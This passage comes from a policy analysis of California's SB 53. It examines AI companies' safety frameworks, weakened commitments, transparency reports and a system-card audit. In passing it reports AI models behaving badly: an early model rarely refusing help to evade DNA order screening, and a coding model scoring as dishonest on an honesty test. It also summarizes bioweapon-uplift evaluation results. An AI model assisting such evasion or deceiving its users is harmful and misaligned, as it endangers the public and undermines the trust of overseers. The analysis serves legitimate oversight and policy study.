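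Alder recruits 100 biology graduates who have never worked with viruses. Half of them use only the internet, and the other half also use the model. Alder turns off the model's safeguards to measure what the model can do for someone who gets past them. Experts then grade the plans without knowing who had the model. With the model, 17 of 50 people succeed (34%), compared with 6 of 50 (12%) without it.

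34% − 12% = 22 percentage points

The model seems to be just over the threshold. But with groups this small, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 6 to 38 points, so whether the model counts as high-risk depends on exactly how Alder worded its rule:

- If the measured difference decides, the model is high-risk, because 22 is more than 20.
- If a model is high-risk unless the whole interval lies below 20 points, this one is high-risk, and it would have been with a measured difference of only 10.
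- If a model is high-risk only when the whole interval lies above 20 points, this one isn't, and Alder can release it without extra safeguards.

All three rules appear lawful. Someone who read only "at least 20 percentage points" in the framework couldn't tell which one Alder would apply.

If Alder chose the first rule, its framework would bar the release of a high-risk model until the filters that screen requests and answers block at least 95% of attempts to get dangerous biological help. If the filters stopped 930 of 1,000 test attempts, or 93%, Alder's release committee would have to refuse to release the model.

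If Alder improves the filters and they pass a new test, it can release the model. If it releases the model at 93% because a competitor is launching that week, it breaks the law, even if nobody is hurt and the competitor has no filters. The same release would have been lawful if Alder had written 90% into its framework. If it had promised only "safeguards appropriate to the risk", a breach would be very hard to prove.

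The filters also don't address the risks from the unfiltered version that Alder's researchers use or from theft of the weights. Alder needs other measures for these, such as giving only a few named employees access to the unfiltered model. The law requires Alder to describe its approach but again lets Alder decide what that approach is.

### Can a company weaken its framework?

Alder has one more option, which is to change 95% to 90%.

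The law requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", so a company can review its framework without changing it. If it makes a material modification, it must publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't define "material". Lowering the required filter rate would surely qualify, and renaming a committee wouldn't. A company might lower the rate from 95% to 90% in several small steps and call each one immaterial, though a court could well treat them as a single change.

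These rules allow a company to weaken its framework. No official has to approve the change, and the law doesn't say what makes a justification good enough. "Our competitors have released similar models without this safeguard" would apparently be enough, as long as it was true. The framework must still cover all ten matters, and an amendment can't cure an earlier breach. If Alder releases the model at 93% on 1 March and lowers the requirement on 5 March, the lower requirement applies only to later releases.

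The 30 days are harder to interpret, but they presumably start when the company makes the change, so a new rule could take effect before the public hears of it. Suppose Alder lowers the requirement to 90% on 1 March, releases the model on 2 March and publishes the new framework on 31 March. Its website would still show the old requirement for most of the month.

Alder would argue that the 30-day rule only makes sense if a modified framework can exist before the company publishes it. The Attorney General could answer that the law requires the company to comply with and publish the same framework, so the old version binds Alder until the new one replaces it on the website. The Attorney General's reading seems better, because Alder's would let a company excuse almost any breach by producing an internal amendment dated the day before. Until a court decides, a cautious company will publish a weaker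 rule before relying on it.

Even so, the rule improves on purely voluntary policies. A company can still back away from a promise, but it must do so publicly and explain why, and anyone can compare the old framework with the new one.

### Should companies write their own rules?

The main argument for leaving the content to companies is that AI changes too fast for detailed legislation. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey argues that legislators should therefore begin with compulsory disclosure. If the Legislature had written Alder's test into the law, for example, the test might have become useless within a year or two, once every new model could help novices write a good plan and the important question was whether they could carry it out in a laboratory. Alder could replace the test in weeks, while the Legislature would have to pass another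 bill.

Companies also know more about their models than legislators do, which was part of the reasoning behind "trust but verify". There is a political argument too. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says a consensus is emerging on requiring safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

The speed of AI development is an argument only against writing fixed details into law. A law could require "reasonable" safeguards and let the meaning change with the technology, as negligence law has done for cars and medicines. The usual objection is that courts can judge doctors against established professional practice, but AI developers don't have much of it yet, so a judge would have little basis for deciding whether 93% was reasonable. That objection is fairly convincing for now, but it will weaken as companies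 publish more about what they do and others learn what works.

The objection about vague promises is harder to answer. The law punishes a company for breaking a promise but not for making a weak one, so a company that promises a specific figure, such as 95%, takes a legal risk that a company promising "appropriate" safeguards avoids. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that it "remains legally unclear" what counts as a violation. This uncertainty gives lawyers another reason to prefer vague wording. A company could also keep its more ambitious plans in a separate policy and put only the minimum into the framework the law requires.

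Defenders of the law can reply that outsiders can at least see when a framework is vague. The same study argues that numerical scores would let them see whether a company's practices improve or get worse from one version of its framework to the next. This would help if customers, investors or employees cared about the scores. Defenders can also reply that a penalty of at most $1 million per violation is tiny compared with a training run costing hundreds of millions, so it shouldn't much affect how a company words its promises. But a penalty too small to make companies write vaguely is probably also too small to make them obey, and most of the pressure to do either would have to come from the risk to their reputations.

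More detailed requirements would help more. In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Scott Singer and colleagues count the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California has to make in implementing the law. Demanding more detail would be difficult because the law gives no agency express power to write rules about what frameworks contain. The Attorney General could still press for detail by suing over frameworks too thin to count as "compliant."

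Some critics go further and reject the whole approach. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* concludes that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions". It compares the law with ten principles for AI governance and finds partial alignment on three, vague alignment on five and none on two. Some of the low ratings are for things the law was not meant to regulate, such as the provenance of training data. The word "intentions" is also too weak, because the company has to follow its plan. But the analysis is right that the law neither requires audits nor bans the release of a dangerous model.

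Newsom now seems to accept much of this objection. In his November 2026 announcement, he accused President Trump of "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse" by leaving AI regulation to the companies. That criticism is awkward coming from the governor who signed SB 53. The recommendations released that day include state baseline standards, independent testing, and a requirement that companies have verified protocols for shutting down their models.

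The state could set minimum requirements and still let companies decide everything above them in their own frameworks. Security of model weights is probably the best place to start, because computer security has established standards and experienced auditors, and because companies have kept their voluntary promises least well in this area. Setting numerical thresholds for dangerous capabilities in law would be much riskier, because researchers are still working out how to measure those capabilities.

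## What have companies published, and how do the frameworks compare?

Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document to comply with SB 53 and kept their better-known safety policies voluntary. The other large developers seem to rely on the policies they already had. Outside reviewers say the frameworks are too vague to show what a company would do if a model turned out to be dangerous, and most changes to existing commitments have loosened them. SB 53 allows nearly all of these practices.

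### The documents

Anthropic was the first major company to publish its compliance plan, on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). xAI (2025) updated its framework on 30 December, two days before the law took effect, and the updated version states that it complies with the act. OpenAI published its compliance framework on 28 May 2026, almost five months after the law began requiring one.

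*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects every public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks. The table gives the latest versions as of September 2026, mostly from that collection.

| Company | Document | Latest version | Kind of document |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework | Version 2, 24 July 2026 | Separate compliance document; the Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.4, 8 July 2026) is voluntary |
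| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 | Separate compliance document; the Preparedness Framework (version 2, April 2025) stays in use |
| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | 30 June 2026 | Existing safety policy under a new name |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Version 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Existing safety policy |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | Version 2, 7 April 2026 | Existing safety policy under a new name |
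| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2026 | Existing safety policy |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | February 2025 | Existing safety policy, never revised |

Zhu's collection contains no separate compliance document from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft or Amazon. If SB 53 covers these companies, their existing policies presumably must serve as their legal frameworks, and the state can enforce the promises in them. But having a framework doesn't prove that a company is covered, because all four promised at the 2024 Seoul summit, before SB 53 existed, to publish one.

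### Why keep two documents?

When Anthropic published its compliance framework, it said the Responsible Scaling Policy would continue to describe what it considers best practice, "even when that goes beyond or otherwise differs from current regulatory requirements". OpenAI (2026) likewise calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and describes the new *Frontier Governance Framework* as applying the relevant parts to particular legal duties. The *Frontier Governance Framework* also gives practical reasons for keeping the two documents separate. The Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the law, and it doesn't depend on a legal compute threshold. The new document also serves as the public summary of the framework that OpenAI keeps under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

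There is a reasonable case for keeping a separate voluntary policy. Companies tend to word a binding document cautiously because they risk penalties, and a voluntary one lets the safety team keep publishing its more experimental and ambitious ideas.

The drawback is that nobody can enforce the ambitious promises. Brittney Gallagher of The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks changes to AI companies' policies, makes this criticism of Anthropic in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. She calls Anthropic's compliance framework "significantly thinner" than its Responsible Scaling Policy because the framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. She argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic followed the framework, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to follow.

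Anthropic had praised SB 53 partly because the law "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly". Two months later, it dropped the best-known commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Anthropic did this openly and explained why, but SB 53 didn't require it to, because Anthropic had left the promise out of the framework it published under the law.

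A company may not be able to choose which of its documents is binding. The law defines a frontier AI framework by its content, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy seems to fit that definition, so the Attorney General could argue that Anthropic has two frameworks and must comply with both. The more natural reading is that the law requires a company to have one framework and follow it, which leaves the company free to publish other policies. Even so, a company that lied about following its voluntary policy could break the law, because the ban on false statements covers how it manages catastrophic risk in general.

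The scope of OpenAI's binding framework is less clear. The law requires a framework to describe how the company reviews its assessments before it releases a model, and OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for the details. If OpenAI needs that appendix to meet the requirement, the appendix is arguably part of the binding framework.

The Preparedness Framework presumably served as OpenAI's legal framework from January until 28 May, since it is the only earlier OpenAI framework in Zhu's collection. This matters for the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February.

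### What the frameworks commit companies to

The next table compares four companies. It relies partly on Zhu and on the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, publishes about twice a year. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | xAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
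| Risks covered | Cyber offense, CBRN, sabotage and loss of control, harmful manipulation | Cyber offense, CBRN, loss of control, harmful manipulation | Cyber offense, CBRN, loss of control, harmful manipulation | Several, including automated AI research, manipulation and misalignment |
| Thresholds | Risk tiers in each category; those for manipulation are "nascent" | Three tiers each for cyber offense, CBRN and loss of control; none for manipulation | "Acceptance criteria" for each risk, without figures | "Critical capability levels" |
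| Safeguards tied to thresholds | None that bind, according to Gallagher | "Appropriate" measures; no release while the remaining risk is unacceptable | Refusal training, system prompts and filters, "as appropriate"; no release while the risk is unacceptable | Release decisions may take account of how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose |
| Outside assessment | Independent review of security controls | OpenAI "may" consult outside experts and evaluators | May include interviews with experts and red-teaming | The Future of Life Institute recommends an independent audit |
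| Internal use | Risk Reports under the voluntary policy cover some internal models | Covered "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets around oversight | Risks must be acceptable before xAI goes on developing or using a model | Covered since a recent update |
| Who decides | Risk Reports under the voluntary policy go to the board and an independent trust | A Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations; leadership can override it | "Risk owners" manage risks; release depends on "an overall judgment" | An "appropriate governance function" |

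The lists of risks are similar partly because companies are writing for both SB 53 and the European code. Harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in an election, isn't on SB 53's list of dangerous conduct, but companies include it because the European code does. The two Anthropic entries about Risk Reports describe voluntary commitments. Anthropic (2026) promises under its Responsible Scaling Policy to publish these reports every three to six months and have outsiders review them.

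OpenAI's framework has the most detailed thresholds of the legal documents. A model reaches the second CBRN tier if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. The fixed date is a good idea because if OpenAI compared each model with the previous year's models, every step could look small while the total danger kept growing.

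The framework is much less clear about what OpenAI would do at the second tier. It calls for measures "appropriate" to a model's capability and the way OpenAI releases it, but doesn't list the safeguards a second-tier model needs. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached the tier by making a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, so a test result alone doesn't settle it. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. This is like the most cautious rule available to Alder, the imaginary company in the previous section, but OpenAI doesn't promise to do it again.

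Two passages in OpenAI's framework look narrower than the law. OpenAI's summary of the scale of harm that concerns it mentions more than 50 deaths, while the law also counts serious injuries. This probably has no effect, because OpenAI says elsewhere that it uses the law's definition. The passage on internal use is more serious. The law covers every catastrophic risk from internal use, but OpenAI applies its process internally only in some cases, and only for the risk that a model gets around oversight. An employee's misuse of an unreleased model to plan an attack would apparently fall outside the process, although OpenAI's security rules might still cover it.

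xAI (2026) has a stranger gap. Before accepting a risk, according to its framework, "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", but the framework's sections on assessing and reducing risk don't set out any tiers. The same sentence appears word for word in OpenAI's framework from a month earlier, where it refers to tiers that OpenAI does list. SB 53 leaves the choice of thresholds to the company, but it is hard to see how xAI describes its thresholds by mentioning tiers that readers can't find.

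Meta's rules are clearer about when a high-risk model can be released. If testing without safeguards places a model in the "high" risk category, Meta will not release it externally unless it has strong evidence that the safeguards withstand attack and reduce the risk to "moderate" or lower. Meta judges the evidence itself, but outsiders can tell what the company would have to demonstrate.

### How outsiders have scored them

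*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from the nonprofit SaferAI, is the most detailed comparison so far. The researchers scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria and supported each score with quotations and reasons. They adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria include, for example, whether a company states how much risk it will accept, links each danger threshold to a required level of protection, and assigns someone independent to challenge its decisions.

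Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers calculated that an imaginary company matching the best score among the twelve on each criterion would get 54%. So a company could score three times the median using only commitments that some competitor has already made. The gap was widest for governance, where the imaginary company scored 75% and the median was 20%.

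Some weaknesses were nearly universal:

- Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how anyone would measure them.
- Most scored close to zero on looking for dangers outside a fixed list.
- The median score for having an executive responsible for risk was 0%. Only Anthropic described such a role in detail.
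- Seven of the twelve scored 0% on involving internal auditors.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* measures whether a commitment appears in a document, not how safe a company is, so a careful company with a short document would score badly. The benchmark comes from an earlier paper by some of the same people, and a company might reasonably doubt that nuclear power is the right model for software. That doubt applies less to the 54% figure, which depends only on what AI companies have themselves been willing to promise. The study came out in December 2025 and scored policies that companies had published voluntarily, so Anthropic's 34% is for its Responsible Scaling Policy. If Gallagher is right, the compliance framework would score lower.

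A company with the median score could still comply with SB 53. The law doesn't require a stated risk tolerance, an executive risk officer or an internal audit. It does require the company to describe its governance practices, so a framework with no information about who is responsible would be unlawful, but a company could meet the requirement by naming a committee with no real power.

The Future of Life Institute used a quite different method and reached a similar ranking. For its July 2026 index, seven outside experts read evidence about nine companies and gave grades in six areas, including safety frameworks. The grades for frameworks were:

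| Company | Grade for safety frameworks |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic | B− |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| Meta | C− |
| xAI | D |
| Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud | D− |
| DeepSeek and Mistral | F |

The experts set their own weights, and the institute averages their grades without publishing who gave which grade, so the difference between a C and a C+ doesn't mean much. The evidence stops at 3 June 2026, so it covers OpenAI's new framework but not xAI's current one. According to the index, companies have published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but these still have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to stop a release.

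### What changes when a framework changes

Scores describe a framework at one point in time, but the law also relies on outsiders noticing when a company weakens its framework. Zhu tested whether outsiders can detect such changes.

Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies. A change counted as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its threshold, who had to act, how strongly it bound the company, what the company would disclose, or what followed from a test result. For example, changing "will" to "may" counted, but renumbering a section didn't. For eight of the revisions, the company had published some account of its changes, such as a changelog or blog post. Zhu checked whether someone who read only that account would learn about each material change.

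These eight revisions contained 392 material changes. The accounts clearly identified 140 of them. For another 134 they mentioned the general subject but not what had changed or in which direction, and they missed 118 completely. Zhu calls the share that a reader would miss the silent revision rate, and gives a strict and a lenient version:

strict rate = (118 + 134) / 392 = 64%

lenient rate = 118 / 392 = 30%

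The table shows the latest revision that Zhu traced for each of the six American developers. "Weakened" includes commitments that a company removed or moved to another document.

| Revision | Weakened | Strengthened | Added | Not clearly announced (strict rate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
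| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| Meta, April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| xAI, June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account published |

Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them. If the 173 new commitments are included, weakenings make up just under half of all material changes. Meta added far more commitments than it removed, although many minor additions may not make up for weakening one important commitment.

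Companies were also less clear about weakenings than about strengthenings. On the strict measure, a reader would miss 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the difference almost disappears (33% and 30%). So companies don't seem to omit weakenings much more often than strengthenings, but they tend to mention the subject without saying that the commitment got weaker. Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision was the best in the table in other respects, but its changelog clearly identified eight of the ten strengthened commitments and none of the six weakened ones. Zhu doesn't infer that anyone meant to hide anything, since changelog writers may just be keener to describe what they have added.

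The study's one large weakness is that Zhu was the only human who classified the changes. Versions of Anthropic's Claude did the first pass and the reliability checks, and they often disagreed with Zhu about whether an account had announced a change fully or only partly. When Zhu rechecked the disputed cases, the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, so the lenient rate is less reliable.

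SB 53 doesn't forbid most of this. A company must explain why it made a material change to its legal framework within 30 days of the change, but it can do that well without listing what changed. Zhu found no sign that the duty has helped so far. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions with accounts before 2026 and 67% for the five since, but that is too few revisions to show much either way.

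Microsoft's revision shows how a legal minimum can lower a voluntary standard. In its earlier framework, Microsoft promised to discuss improvements to the framework every six months. In the new one, it promises to do so at least every twelve months, the minimum SB 53 requires. In its changelog, Microsoft explains the change as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", which is true but omits that reviews may now be half as frequent.

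xAI's latest revision is different, because it may have broken the law. The December 2025 framework contained an unusually definite rule: xAI would release a system only if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model lies. xAI had already interpreted an earlier version of this rule generously. Gallagher reports that a week after adopting it in August 2025, the company released a coding model that scored 71.9%, on the grounds that the limit didn't apply to a model for coding. The June 2026 framework drops the figure and says only that xAI applies acceptance criteria to each risk.

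xAI was free to drop the figure, but it had to publish a justification within 30 days. Zhu, writing more than two months later, found no changelog, post or statement about the revision, which made 44 material changes. The new framework does say that xAI may change its approach as it gains experience, but that hardly explains why it removed a particular limit. Unless xAI published an explanation that Zhu missed, this looks like a fairly clear violation. xAI's three earlier revisions also came without any account, but it made those before the law took effect.

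SB 53 makes companies publish their current framework, but it doesn't expressly require them to keep old versions online. Anthropic's compliance framework has gone through four versions, and its changelog describes all of them. By the time Zhu looked, Anthropic had withdrawn the first three from the website that hosted them. Readers can see that Anthropic revised its tiers for all four categories of risk in March 2026 "to better align with our evolving threat models", but not whether the new tiers are stricter. Readers need a saved copy of the old framework to compare it with the new one, and that comparison is the main safeguard against a company quietly weakening its framework.

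Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the framework. A redline, a copy of the document with all edits marked, would satisfy this and take almost no effort to produce. Anthropic already publishes redlines for most revisions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but it didn't publish one for version 3.0, the largest revision.

### The retreat from promises to pause

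That version contained the change critics mention most. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to stop on their own if a model came too close to a danger threshold. One of the index's reviewers called this a "moving goalpost".

Anthropic weakened its promise in stages. In 2023 it committed to pause training or delay release whenever its models outpaced its safety measures. In 2024 it allowed temporary safeguards instead, if the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy judged them good enough. In version 3.0, published on 24 February, Anthropic (2026) promises to delay only if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will stop delaying once it no longer has a significant lead.

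Anthropic's stated reason is that it wants commitments that are "difficult but still achievable" for one company acting alone, and that the rest requires the whole industry to act together. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that Anthropic couldn't bind itself while competitors were "blazing ahead". This is a serious argument, because if the most careful company stops and the others don't, the world may get the same dangerous models from less careful developers. But competitors were already racing ahead when Anthropic made the promise, which was valuable mainly because it was supposed to hold in that situation.

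Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, gave a less familiar reason. According to Gallagher, he said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to a dangerous capability could trigger a ruinous slowdown. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments as a result. SB 53 has the same problem, because it makes a company's rules binding but leaves the company to decide whether its own model has triggered them. The stricter the rule, the more the company gains by finding that its model is just under the threshold.

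The other companies' changes mostly make their safeguards depend on evidence or on competitors. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones, and OpenAI states this plainly in its changelog. Google DeepMind introduced its rule about the risk a model adds beyond competitors' models in September 2025. In the same revision, it removed the example of a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress from one of its thresholds for automated AI research. The threshold now refers only to substantial acceleration over "historical rates". Google DeepMind described its thresholds as "sharpened" in its announcement. Meta replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models and reported this in its changelog.

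SB 53 permits a company to make any of these changes. If the promise was only in a voluntary policy, the company doesn't have to publish a justification. The clauses about competitors are the most worrying, because each company could lawfully lower its safeguards to match those of the least careful one and give an honest explanation for doing so.

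## What must a transparency report say, and when is it due?

A transparency report covers a particular model, while a framework applies to a company's frontier models in general. The company must publish the report by the time outsiders can use the model.

### Seven facts and four summaries

Under the text that the California Legislature enacted, every frontier developer's report must contain:

- the developer's website;
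- a way for a person to contact the developer;
- the model's release date;
- the languages it supports;
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images;
- its intended uses;
- any restrictions or conditions that apply generally to its use.

Readers would learn almost nothing about safety from a report with only these facts. Suppose Birch, a start-up with no revenue, has trained a model well above the compute threshold. Its report could list a web address, a support email, a release date, English and Spanish as the supported languages, text as the output, "general office work" as the intended use and a ban on illegal uses. The report would comply even if Birch's own tests had shown that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, as long as Birch made no misleading statement about the danger.

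A large developer must also summarize:

- the catastrophic-risk assessments of the model that it carried out under its framework;
- the results of those assessments;
- how far outside evaluators took part;
- the other steps it took to follow its framework for this model.

Because the duty covers assessments done "under its framework," what a company has to summarize depends on the tests it commits to there. If Alder, the imaginary company from earlier, promises a trial with 100 biology graduates, it has to summarize that trial, but if its framework calls only for a multiple-choice quiz, it has to summarize the quiz. Alder arguably wouldn't have to summarize an alarming experiment that its researchers ran on their own initiative.

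The last item is potentially the most useful, because it lets readers compare what a company did with what it promised. Alder would have to explain what it did to meet its rule that filters block 95% of dangerous requests. But the law doesn't define "summary", and Alder could probably write that the filters "met the required standard" without giving the figure.

Developers can publish the required information in a larger document, such as a system card, instead of a separate report. This saves work for companies that already write system cards, but readers may have to search a long document for the required items. The law encourages companies to match or exceed the industry's best practices in these reports, but doesn't require it.

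### What counts as deploying a model?

A developer must publish the report by the time it deploys the model. It does not have to publish one for a model it deployed before 2026, unless it later deploys a substantially modified version.

According to the definition that AGORA reproduces, to "deploy" a frontier model means to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving a third party access doesn't count if the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

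**A public launch** clearly counts as deployment. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers both models, the same day. Putting a model's weights online for anyone to download is also deployment, because others can then copy and modify them.

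**A preview for selected customers** normally requires a report too. One customer is enough, because the definition requires only "a third party". In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, called it the first model since GPT-2 to be initially withheld in this way. Anthropic still published its *System Card* (2026) for the model on 7 April. The law required a report if the model was above the compute threshold and any outside organization was using it for its own work.

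A company that releases a model in stages has to publish its transparency report by the first stage. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organizations before releasing it to ChatGPT's paying users, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). The law required OpenAI to publish the report by the time those organizations got access, unless they were given access mainly to test the model.

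Early access for customers is harder to classify. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it published feedback from customers who had run their own tests on the model before the launch. If Anthropic gave them access mainly for testing, it hadn't yet deployed the model. But if a bank used a preview in its daily work for two months and sent back a page of comments, that would look much more like use than testing. The law doesn't specify whose purpose counts. The developer's probably does, because the exclusion describes why the developer made the model available. Whether the customer paid and how long it had access would be good evidence of that purpose.

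**A model shared for evaluation** doesn't need a transparency report yet. SecureBio, which works on biological threats, describes one such case in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It got access on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings on 30 October and a final report on 13 November, four days before the launch. SecureBio found that an early variant, tested with OpenAI's external biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help evading DNA order screening. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused all of them. If sharing the model had counted as deployment, OpenAI would have had to publish its transparency report on 26 October, before the tests that the report was supposed to cover.

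**A model used only internally** doesn't need a transparency report, however capable it is. According to Hale's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (2026), OpenAI called off the release of GPT-6.1 in September 2026. OpenAI did not have to publish a report on the model unless it had already given it to outsiders for something other than development or testing. The state may still receive a confidential summary of the risks from a company's internal use of such a model.

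It's less clear whether sharing a model with a parent or sister company counts as deployment. The law defines affiliates in order to add up their revenue, but doesn't specify whether they are third parties. A separately incorporated company is a different legal person, so it's safer to assume that letting its staff use the model for ordinary work is deployment.

On the natural reading of "use", the duty also applies when a developer sells only a product that contains the model. For example, Anthropic gives only vetted people and organizations direct access to Claude Mythos 5.1, but all its enterprise customers can use Claude Security, a code scanner that runs on the model.

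### When does an update need its own report?

Developers largely decide when a model is "substantially modified" and needs a new report. A large developer must explain its test in its framework, but a smaller one has no framework, so outsiders may never learn its test.

OpenAI published a separate card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), when it updated those two models in October. Its subjects include hallucinations, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), and whether the models obey restrictions. Anthropic instead amended its existing *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 two days after publishing it in June, noting that the earlier text had described the initial version of one set of safeguards.

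Amending the card is easy to defend when only the safeguards around a model have changed, because a frontier model is something a developer trains, and a filter that screens its answers is separate software. But on a literal reading, a company could remove every filter without modifying the model, and that might increase the danger far more than another month of training would.

If Alder did this, it could be breaking its framework, which requires the filters. Its old report would still describe them online, and the Attorney General could argue that the description had become a misleading statement. But both arguments depend on what Alder had written. It would be better if companies treated a major cut in safeguards as a substantial modification, and they can write that into their frameworks.

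Gradual updates cause a different problem. Imagine that Alder calls an update substantial if it raises the model's score on a test of dangerous knowledge by at least 10 points. It then releases five updates that each add 4 points:

5 × 4 = 20 points

The law doesn't specify whether Alder should compare each update with the previous one or with the version in its last report. If it uses the previous update, it never has to publish a new report. If it uses the version in its last report, the third update requires a new one, because the score has risen by 12 points.

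### Checking a system card against the law

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, runs to more than 200 pages. The two models share the same weights, but Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity for vetted users. Anthropic mentions SB 53 in the card. The table assumes the model is above the compute threshold.

| Required item | What Anthropic published | Enough? |
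| --- | --- | --- |
| Website | Its address, on the cover | Yes |
| Way to make contact | A link to its support page | Yes |
| Release date | The date on the cover, and a statement that cards come out alongside releases | Probably |
| Languages | Claude is "multilingual" and usually answers in the user's language; quality varies | Doubtful without a list |
| Kinds of output | Text only | Yes |
| Intended uses | General use for Fable; biology and security work by vetted users for Mythos | Probably |
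| Restrictions | A link to the usage policy, and an account of what the safeguards block | Yes |
| Summary of risk assessments | Tests for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research and misaligned behavior | Yes |
| Results | Scores, expert ratings and a conclusion for the main risks | Yes |
| Outside evaluators | Anthropic ran most tests itself; it names several outside partners and describes their work | Yes |
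| Other steps under the framework | Filters, access controls, a bug bounty, plans for responding to jailbreaks, protection of the weights | Yes |

The weakest entry is one of the simplest. A reader can't tell from "multilingual" which languages Anthropic supports. The card also contains results from multilingual benchmarks, but Anthropic doesn't necessarily support every language it tests. Anthropic could fix this with one sentence, and the Attorney General seems unlikely to sue over it. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the corresponding section of the November card for Claude Fable 5.2 has no meaningful differences from earlier ones, so its basic facts would probably get similar marks.

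Anthropic published much more than a summary on catastrophic risk. It has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks that involve planning how to obtain a dangerous virus. Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. On virology questions that include images, the model scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. It did much worse at designing DNA fragments that would evade screening and assemble into a virus, meeting all five criteria for only one of ten viruses. Anthropic doubts that this last test is very informative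 about real biology and plans to drop it.

The evidence on CB-2 is more mixed. On an RNA sequence design task, the model did better on average than three quarters of the 57 skilled people who had attempted it. In another exercise, seven of nine participants thought they couldn't have completed the task without the model. But biology experts who tried to plan attacks with its help gave it a median rating of 2 out of 4, which means it saves an expert time and fills gaps in neighboring fields. One of the three chemists gave it 0. Reviewers also found that it rarely produced new ideas and that it made mistakes only specialists would catch.

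Anthropic concluded from this that the model hadn't reached CB-2. That conclusion is a judgment, since no single score determines it, but readers have enough evidence to challenge it. The law would probably have allowed Anthropic to describe the tests in one paragraph and state its conclusion in one sentence.

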